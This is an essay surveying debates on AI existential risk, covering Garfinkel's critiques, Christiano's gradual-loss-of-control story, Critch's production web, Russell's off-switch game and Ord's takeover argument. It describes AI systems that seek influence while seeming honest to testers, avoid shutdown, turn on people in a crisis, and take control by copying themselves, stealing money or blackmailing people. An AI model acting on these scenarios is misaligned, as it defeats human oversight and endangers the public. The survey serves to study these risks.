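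The cleaning robot's mistakes are easy to notice because anyone can see a ripped cushion. Garfinkel also considered an AI that plans cities, an example he took from Christiano. Its developers would need fairly good alignment methods to get plans that made sense. But there might be an "unhappy valley" in which their methods were good enough to produce sensible-looking plans but not good enough to give the system the right goals. He also acknowledged that someone who wanted to cause destruction might keep training a system that everyone else could see was dangerous.

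The participant who had suggested a small lead might be enough also thought the classic argument could survive the objection about training. An AI might seem aligned throughout training and reveal a slightly wrong goal only once it was the most powerful agent on Earth, a situation its developers could not reproduce beforehand. Garfinkel replied that alignment methods that looked promising would have to produce systems willing to commit mass murder, and people would have to miss the problem until one of those systems was capable of it. He doubted either would happen, but acknowledged that arguments about mesa-optimisation might be a reason to think the first more likely.

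Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. People who worry about it often make the same comparison with evolution as in Ngo's target loading problem, noting that humans use birth control even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes. The argument was only a few months old when Lempel and colleagues recorded the interview, and Garfinkel said that he did not properly understand it. He suggested that our ancestors evolved simpler goals, such as food and sex, because their brains could not represent the idea of passing on genes. An AI that could understand what its developers wanted might, with enough further training, come to pursue that directly.

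Garfinkel used evolution to illustrate how goals and abilities develop together, since there is no clean separation between genes for intelligence and genes for goals. But the example is awkward for him, because people still ended up with goals other than reproduction. This suggests that developing goals and abilities together doesn't guarantee the right goals. Joint development does make a superintelligent paperclip-maker less likely to appear by accident, because such a crude goal would cause obviously bad behaviour early in training. It offers much less protection against a goal that leads to good behaviour in every situation the developers have tested.

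Another participant in the thread found Garfinkel's argument unpersuasive and gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a possible counterexample. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, which gave it broad abilities before any user prompted it to do a particular task. Later chatbots fit both accounts to some extent. They acquire much of their ability by learning to predict text, but developers then use human feedback to make them follow instructions well enough for people to want them.

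### The aeroplane windows

Garfinkel thought that much writing about instrumental convergence relied on an unstated argument about probabilities. The argument was that people will eventually build systems that pursue goals very effectively, and most goals would lead such a system to seize resources and stop anyone who might switch it off, so there is a good chance that people will build a system that does these things.

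Garfinkel objected that most possible versions of a technology can have a property that the actual version lacks. If an aeroplane has twenty windows, each either open or closed, all but one of the 1,048,576 combinations leave at least one window open. It would still be foolish to predict that engineers will build aeroplanes with open windows. Similarly, there are far more ways to scatter a chair's atoms than to keep it whole, so most possible preferences about the atoms in a room would require someone to tear up the furniture, but evolution did not give people preferences like that.

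The example defeats an argument that only counts possible designs. It does not show that AI developers will choose a safe one, because aeroplane builders have advantages that AI developers may lack. Aeroplane builders know what a closed window is and can easily check for one. AI developers mostly reward behaviour, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well during training. Aeroplane builders also gain nothing by leaving a window open, whereas an AI that refuses to gather power has fewer ways to achieve its goals, as a participant in the thread pointed out. If several groups were competing to build AGI, a group whose system sought power might have an advantage.

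The argument from instrumental convergence therefore needs a further premise that the training methods developers actually use are likely to produce dangerous goals, and that the developers will not notice and correct these goals in time. Garfinkel said the important question was whether the process that produces a technology tends towards harmless designs.

He expected AI development to do so, mainly for the reasons behind his other objections. Developers would see bad designs fail as long as progress was gradual, and they would have to give a system roughly the right goals to make it useful. He also thought that small changes to a neural network's parameters usually have small effects on its behaviour, so developers can improve a system step by step. New environments can change its behaviour more, but at the time they mostly made systems incompetent. For instance, a self-driving car trained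 on good roads might veer off an icy one, but it wouldn't begin to pursue some other goal skilfully. Someone who rejects this account of training can therefore agree with everything Garfinkel says about aeroplanes and still expect dangerous AI.

### False premises or missing ones?

Soren's broader complaint was that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about an intelligence explosion. Soren also thought an interview was a poor format for criticising texts, because people speak less precisely than they write and Garfinkel did not point to particular passages. Lempel responded with links to four documents in which Garfinkel had written up some of his arguments. Soren had seen them but set them aside early on.

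The complaint has some force against the aeroplane example, because Bostrom did not rely only on how many goals are possible. He also claimed that a simple goal would be easier to give a machine than humanlike values. In his slides *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Garfinkel described a similar risk in which people might deploy systems with simple goals to do jobs, such as policing or city planning, that require more nuanced ones. Bostrom's argument does include a premise about how developers build AI, but Garfinkel's cleaning robot example casts doubt on it. Garfinkel also noted that Bostrom's chapter on giving AI systems goals contains only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, the main method developers were using to train systems to act.

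Sammy Martin argued in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* that the classic claims Garfinkel criticized were all correct in the abstract, but that people had applied them too literally. For example, sufficiently capable AI might cause very fast progress even if that progress did not begin suddenly or come from one system. Martin compared the classic arguments to the vague early ideas of a new science, which later researchers make more precise, and thought that any argument for AI risk would still need them, along with further premises.

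Garfinkel agreed that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses were true as usually stated. He thought they came nowhere near establishing a high risk, although many writers had treated them as almost sufficient. He did not grant that the claims about fast progress were true. In their debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected economic growth to become much faster, but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. If the change is unlikely to be sudden and localised, the classic argument has a false premise and also lacks some premises it needs.

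Martin's account helps explain why later writers could keep so many of the old ideas. It works less well as a defence of the original argument, whose conclusion depended on the literal versions of those ideas.

Another reader objected that critics had noticed many of these problems long before Garfinkel, who agreed and gave Hanson and Grace as examples. He also thought most of the arguments for gradual progress were already available in the mid-2000s, so new evidence alone could not explain why opinions had changed so recently. He suspected people had deferred to one another too much, each assuming that somebody better informed had already checked the arguments. One participant in the thread doubted that the change was so recent, and recalled staff at important organisations saying in 2017 that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model".

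### What Garfinkel concluded

Garfinkel compared himself to someone who reads a mathematical proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true and the proof may be repairable, but the reader can't treat the matter as settled. Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI accident fell roughly tenfold. In the thread he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe of any kind in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He thought this was lower than most people in the field would say, but more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

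Most of his remaining worry about accidents came from a simpler argument. AI systems already have safety problems, future systems may be extremely powerful, and the harm they can do may grow with their power. This argument requires neither a sudden jump nor a machine with a single crude goal, but it gives little idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

Garfinkel did not think AI's importance alone made it a priority. He pointed out that an Englishman in 1780 could probably have done little to make industrialisation turn out better for people today. Someone who wants to improve the distant future needs to find a choice that could go either way and whose effects will last.

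Garfinkel had more sympathy for some newer arguments about AI accidents, but thought their proponents had not developed them enough. He used Christiano's 2019 essay on gradual loss of control as an example. Hanson criticised it in a post that takes about five minutes to read, Christiano responded, and then the discussion fizzled out. Garfinkel said that if the whole case for AI as an existential risk depended on a few such posts, he would not be comfortable encouraging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers because of it. He thought people would be similarly worried if the case for acting on climate change rested on a couple of blog posts and one book that many supporters of action had moved away from.

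He nevertheless wanted the field to grow. In the talk he called AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". He thought no other cause offered a sure way to improve the long-term future, and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the very long term in mind. He thought a machine-learning researcher who cared about the distant future should consider alignment, but he would not have encouraged a biologist already inclined to work on pandemics to switch to AI. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) includes the interview, and its inclusion there makes him sound more dismissive than he was.

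Garfinkel asked people who worked on AI risk to write down their own reasons for worrying about it, even if they repeated one another. He thought someone who knew the existing debates and some basic economics, and had five free hours a week, could improve on the writing available. He didn't think they would all have to write books.

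## Christiano's account of gradual loss of control, 2019

Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong in March 2019, a year after arguing that weaker AI systems would transform the world before very powerful ones arrived. It was the first widely read story of an AI catastrophe in which no single system leaps ahead of the rest, though Christiano said none of his concerns were new. The essay takes about ten minutes to read, and Garfinkel thought it too thin to support a whole field.

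Christiano described the two problems he considered most important if people failed to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. People might use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure and slowly lose their say in where society is going. Training might also produce AI systems that seek influence, in which case people could lose control abruptly.

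### Measured success and real success

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make society better is much harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was good. Machine learning works by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well, so Christiano expected machine learning to make people far better at reaching measurable goals than the goals they really have.

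One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Better patrols would cut burglaries to 900 and reports to about 540. A reporting form so tedious that half of those 600 victims gave up would cut reports to 300 without preventing any burglaries. If the city rewards an AI system for reducing reports, the system will favour the tedious form. The city could instead ask residents how safe they feel, but an AI system could make them feel safer by keeping bad news from them. He thought law enforcement would eventually hide its failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens.

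This is objective misspecification occurring in many systems at once, and it doesn't require any of them to have a secret plan. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors who try to use their money to change the world end up with advisers who only convince them that they have done so.

People would correct such mistakes for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. As society became more complicated, this work would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error and need something to measure. Reformers would eventually face opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people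 really would be getting richer for some time.

People can lose control this way without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They lose power because their reasoning can no longer compete with AI's, and they fail to correct the goals AI pursues because doing so has come to depend on AI.

Garfinkel doubted this story because people have relied on more measures and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, while life has kept getting better. That is good evidence that measured success doesn't always diverge from real success when people pursue it hard. But people could check and replace their measures throughout that period, and Christiano was predicting what would happen once they no longer could. Another reader expected people to keep up by using AI to improve their own reasoning, an approach Christiano himself had promoted.

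### Systems that seek influence

During training, a computer tries out many policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation, and keeps adjusting the ones that score well. Suppose one of these policies aims to gain influence and understands the world well enough to plan. It will do its assigned job well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. It will then score as well as a policy with the intended goal, so selecting for high scores won't remove it.

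Christiano did not know how often this would happen. He was worried because influence is useful for many goals besides the intended one, but Garfinkel's example of aeroplane windows shows why counting such goals proves little. Christiano also gave a reason for doubt. Because training changes successful policies in small steps, it might arrive at roughly the right goal before any policy was clever enough to raise its score by seeking influence. But if the goal were still slightly wrong by then, a little more influence-seeking might improve the score as much as a better grasp of the intended goal would. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

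Influence-seeking behavior would also be difficult to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. To catch systems that only seem honest, testers need to understand something that the systems don't. Once AI can outthink people, the testers will have to be AI systems too, and their training could have made them seek influence as well.

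At first the influence-seekers would make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Some would fail early. For example, an automated company might run off with its money, or a policing system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. These would be warning shots, but Christiano worried that people might contain the small failures so well that they never saw a medium-sized one, and so never became alarmed enough to adopt an expensive solution.

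The greatest danger comes when society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure, and it might unfold as follows:

1. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster puts some automated systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail.
2. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions.
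3. Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from keeping people's trust.
4. Frightened people make further mistakes, and when the crisis ends the influence-seeking systems are too sophisticated for anyone to get rid of.

In this sequence, a shock suddenly changes how much AI systems gain by obeying, and it can affect many systems at once. The result is a treacherous turn by many systems rather than one, and it does not require a jump in AI capability at any point. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that the automated forces ignore it.

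Ngo questioned why the most influential systems would want a catastrophe, since they would have the most to lose and a reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords around the same time without much coordination. Dai also suggested that AI systems might act because they expected people to try to take their influence back. Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful each system was. He argued that a group of systems would struggle to cause a catastrophe against opposition if each had the power of a company, but could do so fairly easily if each had the power of a country. The essay doesn't settle this, and another reader who went back to it for examples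 complained that it never explained whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for a failure to be permanent.

Some readers also took the essay to mean that AI would never seize control by force. In an exchange with the researcher Carl Shulman, Christiano said he did expect a robot takeover, perhaps about a year after things went badly wrong. So his account is gradual mainly in that many systems share the growing power. If take-off were fast enough, he expected the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory.

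### Why rivals might not protect people

As Shah and Garfinkel pointed out, AI systems of similar power could displace people even if no single system dominated. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not reverse such a change. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. Together, the workers would by then be much more powerful than humans, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want people to reverse it. The workers could agree on this even while competing fiercely with one another.

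People could grow richer while losing control. Suppose that people control 100 units of resources and AI systems control 10. If the human total doubles to 200 while the AI total grows a hundredfold to 1,000, the human share falls from 91 per cent to 17 per cent. Christiano cared about the share because it affects who decides what happens in the long run, and because a small share would leave people in a weak position if a conflict broke out.

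### Hanson and the economics of agents

Hanson thought Christiano's story conflicted with what economists know about delegation. A principal is someone who relies on an agent to act for them, as shareholders rely on managers. The agent can often earn something extra, called an agency rent, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that rents and other losses should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an estate produces 100 and the owner loses 10 to a steward, a better steward who produces 200 might cost the owner 20, leaving the owner with 180 instead of 90.

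For people to end up much worse off, the losses would have to grow far faster than the gains. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest losses. He also imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted the child would be worse off with cleverer ones. He thought anyone who considered AI a radical exception should have to show why.

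Christiano replied that these models usually assume a perfectly rational principal too. A principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks information, and lack of information is a well-known cause of agency problems. He also changed the example so that the king next door acquires much cleverer advisers. The child then has to rely more on their own advisers to keep up, and gives away more and more influence. Hanson answered that economists had modelled principals with limited rationality without finding huge rents, and asked for a concrete model that showed such rents.

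The researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that most of this literature assumes someone can enforce contracts, whereas advisers have sometimes deposed child rulers. A commenter pointed out that this example supports the case only if child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones.

In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required extreme agency rents. He said it didn't. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich, and the great harm would come later, from how they used their wealth and influence. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an agent who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots the principal. Economists who study agency rents can estimate how much she earns, but their work doesn't cover how she uses the money.

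They also found the existing models a poor guide to machines smarter than their employers. After a long search and conversations with several contract theory specialists, they had found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models' results also tend to change with their assumptions. The models are no better suited to Bostrom's scenario, in which the principal doesn't know about a catastrophic action open to the agent, because most of them assume that the principal knows every option.

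Garfinkel later said that Carlier and Davidson had largely persuaded him. Hanson was right that economic theory doesn't show that cleverer agents cause large losses, but the theory has barely studied the case that matters. His misreading of Christiano's essay was understandable, because its talk of extortion and theft suggests that people become poorer in absolute terms. The size of agency rents still matters to Christiano's clarified version, because AI systems that earned almost nothing for themselves would have little to build influence with. Tasks that are hard to monitor would raise these rents, while competition among easily copied AI systems would lower them.

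Hanson and Christiano may also disagree about what counts as a disaster. Hanson had written elsewhere that people could live comfortably on a kind of retirement income in a world run by robots, as long as the robots respected property law. Christiano doubted that property rights would be that secure, especially in space. Even if they were, people would have lost most of their influence over the future, which could qualify as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

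### Prepotence and the production web

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described dangerous AI without referring to superintelligence or any single agent. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. A collection of systems can be prepotent together, and a system with quite narrow abilities can also be prepotent, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by replicating faster than its immune system can respond.

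Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent technology would probably kill everyone if nobody tried to make it safe. People need oxygen, fresh water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Large changes that last long enough are therefore likely to remove something people need. They leave open how much effort it would take to prevent this.

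They also describe how an economy could become prepotent. Automated companies might spread through mining, energy and manufacturing until they could supply one another with everything they needed. People would then have nothing to offer in trade and no way to influence what the companies did. No single developer would have built this economy, so nobody in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

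In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) turned the idea into several stories about a "production web". In one, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, and people receive so many cheap goods that regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the firms are not protecting humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need to survive.

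Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and the ending stays the same. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. In the production web, the pressure to produce more cheaply keeps the process going, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little.

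One reader asked why an aligned firm could not automate just as fully, trade in the same web and then use its profits as its shareholders wished. This is a serious problem for the view that competition alone is to blame. In Critch's story, training gives the firms opaque objectives that drift away from human interests. Firms with aligned AI might still pollute the air, since each firm gains from its own production while everyone shares the damage, but their owners could agree on limits and have the firms obey them.

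### Disempowerment by aligned machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, went furthest in explaining loss of control without misaligned AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, so businesses have to pay people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas that badly harm the communities that hold them tend to die out with those communities.

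If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, these institutions can carry on without people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Using one institution to repair another may not help. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they will depend on the government's payments and it will no longer depend on their taxes. People might live well but have little influence or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can outbid them.

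The strongest criticism of this account comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and imagine a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies and countries that limit AI to lose ground to those that don't, and they don't estimate how strong resistance or competition would be. Resistance may not be reassuring either, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

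The accounts differ in how much they depend on misaligned AI:

| Account | Does it need misaligned AI? | What competition does |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's story about measurement | Yes. AI systems pursue measures that leave out what people want. | Makes it costly for any country to hold back |
| Christiano's story about influence | Yes. AI systems seek influence that nobody intended them to have. | Adds to the pressure to rely on AI |
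| Production web (Critch) | Yes, as he tells it. | Drives firms to automate and governments to relax their rules |
| Flash war (Critch) | No. A false alarm sets off automatic retaliation between two countries. | Leads each country to threaten the other with annihilation |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | No. Each AI system can do exactly what its user asks. | Leads firms and governments to replace people |

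The question about the aligned firm applies even more strongly to gradual disempowerment. If every AI system served its user faithfully, people could ask their systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them negotiate limits. Kulveit and colleagues favour building AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they don't think aligning each system is enough, because every user might still do better by automating, regardless of what the others did. They also doubt that owning shares would protect people for long, and mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs without their servants having to betray them.

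## The popular books of 2019–2020: Russell, Ord and Christian

Christiano wrote for people who already followed the debate about AI risk, but three books made the case for concern to a general audience. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord surveyed threats to humanity's long-term future, from asteroids to AI, in *The Precipice* (2020). The writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem* later in 2020.

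An intelligence explosion was central to Bostrom's argument. These books put more weight on the objectives people give machines. Bostrom had also worried about badly stated objectives, but Russell and Christian could point to examples in systems that millions of people already used.

### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell starts from the usual definition, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI and finds the same approach in other fields, such as control engineering, where designers build systems to minimise a cost function. He objects that people can't state everything they care about, and that a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing an incomplete objective. The mathematician Norbert Wiener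 gave a similar warning in 1960, after he saw a program learn to play checkers far better than its creator.

Russell compares the problem to the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and then couldn't eat. His modern example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers usually design it to maximise clicks, and might expect it to learn what each user likes. But it can also get more clicks by making users more predictable, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He also blames these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, which is a much larger claim than his argument needs. The example works as long as changing people's preferences raises the number of clicks, whether or not anyone at the company intended the change.

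He also describes a "gorilla problem", which You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarises. About ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas and humans separated, and the human branch became more intelligent. The future of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. If people build machines much more intelligent than themselves, it's unclear why people would fare better than gorillas have. Humans took millions of years to gain their lead, so the comparison doesn't require a fast take-off. Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would want, people can at least try to choose what their machines will pursue.

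Russell thought that AI progress could be abrupt, and used a story from the history of nuclear energy to argue for preparing early. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of it the next morning, then thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk. Russell expected AI to need several more breakthroughs, and thought nobody could predict when they would come. But his argument about objectives would apply equally to machines that took decades to develop.

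Some who took up the argument kept the intelligence explosion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual case for concern, beginning with King Midas. The third step in this reconstruction is a rapid intelligence explosion, which explains how a machine with the wrong objective becomes too powerful for people to correct. Russell explains this instead by supposing that the machine is already superintelligent. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book, he argues that such a machine would foresee and prevent any attempt to switch it off.

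To replace the standard model, Russell proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Researchers study machines of this kind with assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

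### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. It tries to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

Russell's book illustrates the game with a robot called Rob, who is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Its options compare as follows:

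- If Rob books without asking, the expected value is halfway between −40 and +60, which is 10.
- If Rob switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. There is a 40 per cent chance that she refuses and gets 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is worth 8 more than booking, because Alice's refusal protects her from a 40 per cent chance of a loss averaging 20. Rob doesn't need a separate rule about obeying Alice to let her stop the booking, since she will do so only when it would be bad for her.

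The benefit of asking depends on Rob's uncertainty. If the average value stays at 10 but Rob becomes more certain, the advantage shrinks and then disappears:

| What Rob believes the booking is worth | Book | Switch off | Ask | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Anything from −10 to +30 | 10 | 0 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

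More generally, suppose the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*a* and *b*, where *b* is at least as large as *a*. Asking then beats booking by *a*²/(2(*a* + *b*)) on average, which approaches zero as the possible loss *a* does.

Once Rob is certain, any doubt about Alice's judgement gives it a reason not to ask. If the hotel is worth exactly 10 and she would mistakenly refuse it one time in ten, asking is worth only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is optimal for a completely certain robot only if the person always chooses correctly. As an example, they said that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. A machine built on the standard model treats its objective as certain, even if its designers stated it wrongly.

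### Criticism of the off-switch result

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a machine uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. The first is that it might not want to learn more about those preferences. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to pay special attention to the worst possible outcome might avoid even free information, because it could be misled. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic situations, so a sensible machine would allow for its own mistakes.

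Neth's second reason is that Alice might give the wrong answer. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth anything from −10 to +90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, where *e* is the probability that Alice gives the wrong answer. Rob should therefore stop asking if she is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. In Russell's original example, asking is worth 18 − 26*e*, and Rob should keep asking unless she is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. A robot that is already confident about what Alice wants should therefore stop asking her at a much lower error rate.

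Neth accepts that it would be rational for Rob to ignore Alice if he believes she is probably mistaken, but Rob's beliefs might be badly wrong. Russell wanted machines to be uncertain because people can't write down the right objective. If Alice can make mistakes, the designers instead have to give Rob the right starting beliefs about her preferences, which may be just as hard. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, which a sufficiently confident machine might carry out without asking.

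A machine might avoid being switched off even if it shares the goal of a perfectly rational person. Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues (2024) found in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that when the machine knows things the person doesn't, the best strategy can involve avoiding shutdown. For instance, a machine booking a hotel might know that the only cheaper one has closed but be unable to tell its user. If she would refuse the expensive hotel because she expected to stay at the cheaper one, the machine could serve her better by booking the expensive one without asking. Very capable machines will probably know many things that their users don't.

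These objections remove the guarantee, but an uncertain machine may still defer in many ordinary cases. A bigger gap is that the game assumes a robot whose goal is already to do what is best for Alice. It shows how such a robot would behave, but not how to train one. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Russell could be right about fixed objectives even if nobody can build the machines he proposes instead.

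### Ord's chapter on unaligned AI

Ord presents the case for AI risk in about thirteen pages, which the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that surpasses people in almost every domain could plausibly arrive this century. In a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, the average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061 that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
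2. Humans control their future because of their mental abilities. If they create something more intelligent, they should expect to lose that control unless they have a very good plan for keeping it.
3. They could keep control by making AI obedient or by giving it goals that match their own, but researchers have found both harder than they expected.
4. In particular, developers often train AI agents with rewards. Human values are too complex to write into a reward by hand, and nobody can yet infer them fully from behaviour, so the agent's goals would leave out things people care about.
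5. Because of instrumental convergence, a sufficiently intelligent agent would seek survival and resources, and it would have reason to plan a treacherous turn.
6. It could take control without robots. It might copy itself across the internet, take over insecure computers, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to act for it.
7. Humanity would then have permanently lost control of its future, which could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

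Ord also explains why people might build such a system despite the danger. If researchers disagree about the risk, those who worry least may be the ones who go ahead. Someone who expects to get most of the benefits might also accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster that everyone else shares. Countries have similar incentives, and would find it hard to check whether rivals were keeping to an agreement.

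None of the seven steps requires sudden progress. Ord says that progress "may come very suddenly", through a research breakthrough, the use of thousands of times more hardware, or AI that improves itself. But he gives this as one of two reasons to start work early. The other is that the world might need more than a couple of decades to prepare. At the end of the takeover story, self-improvement is only one of several ways for the system to gain more power. Ord also mentions a "slow slide" in which people hand power to AI systems with inhuman values, much as in Christiano's account.

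Ord's takeover story still resembles the classic one, because a single system hides its aims and no other AI gets in its way. If progress were gradual, other systems might help people find its hidden copies, and earlier incidents might already have warned them of the danger. Ord partly addresses this objection by pointing out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained enormous power over people about as intelligent as themselves, which suggests that an agent doesn't need a huge lead in intelligence to become very powerful. But none of them took over the whole world or kept power permanently, so the examples don't fully show that an AI could do either without such a lead.

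Ord estimated a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century, though he called this the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. He argued that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid impact.

### Christian and the systems already in use

Christian begins with failures that had already happened. Companies used software to sort job applications and later found that it favoured one sex. Courts used algorithms to help decide bail and parole, and these appeared to assess Black and white defendants differently. Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021) picks out a simpler example from the book, a thermostat that measured the temperature in the wrong place. In each case people gave a system data or a measurement that didn't match what they wanted.

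Parole decisions show why better data might not solve the problem. Suppose a court assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would commit another crime. An algorithm labels 50 people in the first group dangerous and is right about 40 of them. It labels 20 in the second group dangerous and is right about 16. In both groups, 80 per cent of its warnings are correct. But it wrongly labels 20 per cent of the harmless people in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80). Both measures seem relevant to fairness, but an algorithm that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise both when the groups reoffend at different rates. People therefore have to decide what they mean by fairness before they can make an algorithm fair.

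A *Book Review* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes Christian's later chapters as moving closer to the concerns of Russell and Bostrom. Christian explains how machines learn from rewards, curiosity and imitation, and why systems trained with rewards often find unwanted ways to earn them. He then asks whether people could still correct or shut down a very intelligent system. The reviewer had expected vague, abstract arguments and was surprised that most of the book covered ideas researchers had already tested.

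Christian says little about human extinction. His own summary of the book mentions "potentially existential risks" only briefly, and he discusses the distant future mainly at the end of the book. His examples are good evidence that people often give machines the wrong objectives, sometimes without noticing for years, but they don't show that a more capable system would resist correction or take control. The argument for existential risk still needs the kind of reasoning about power and survival that Russell and Ord supply.

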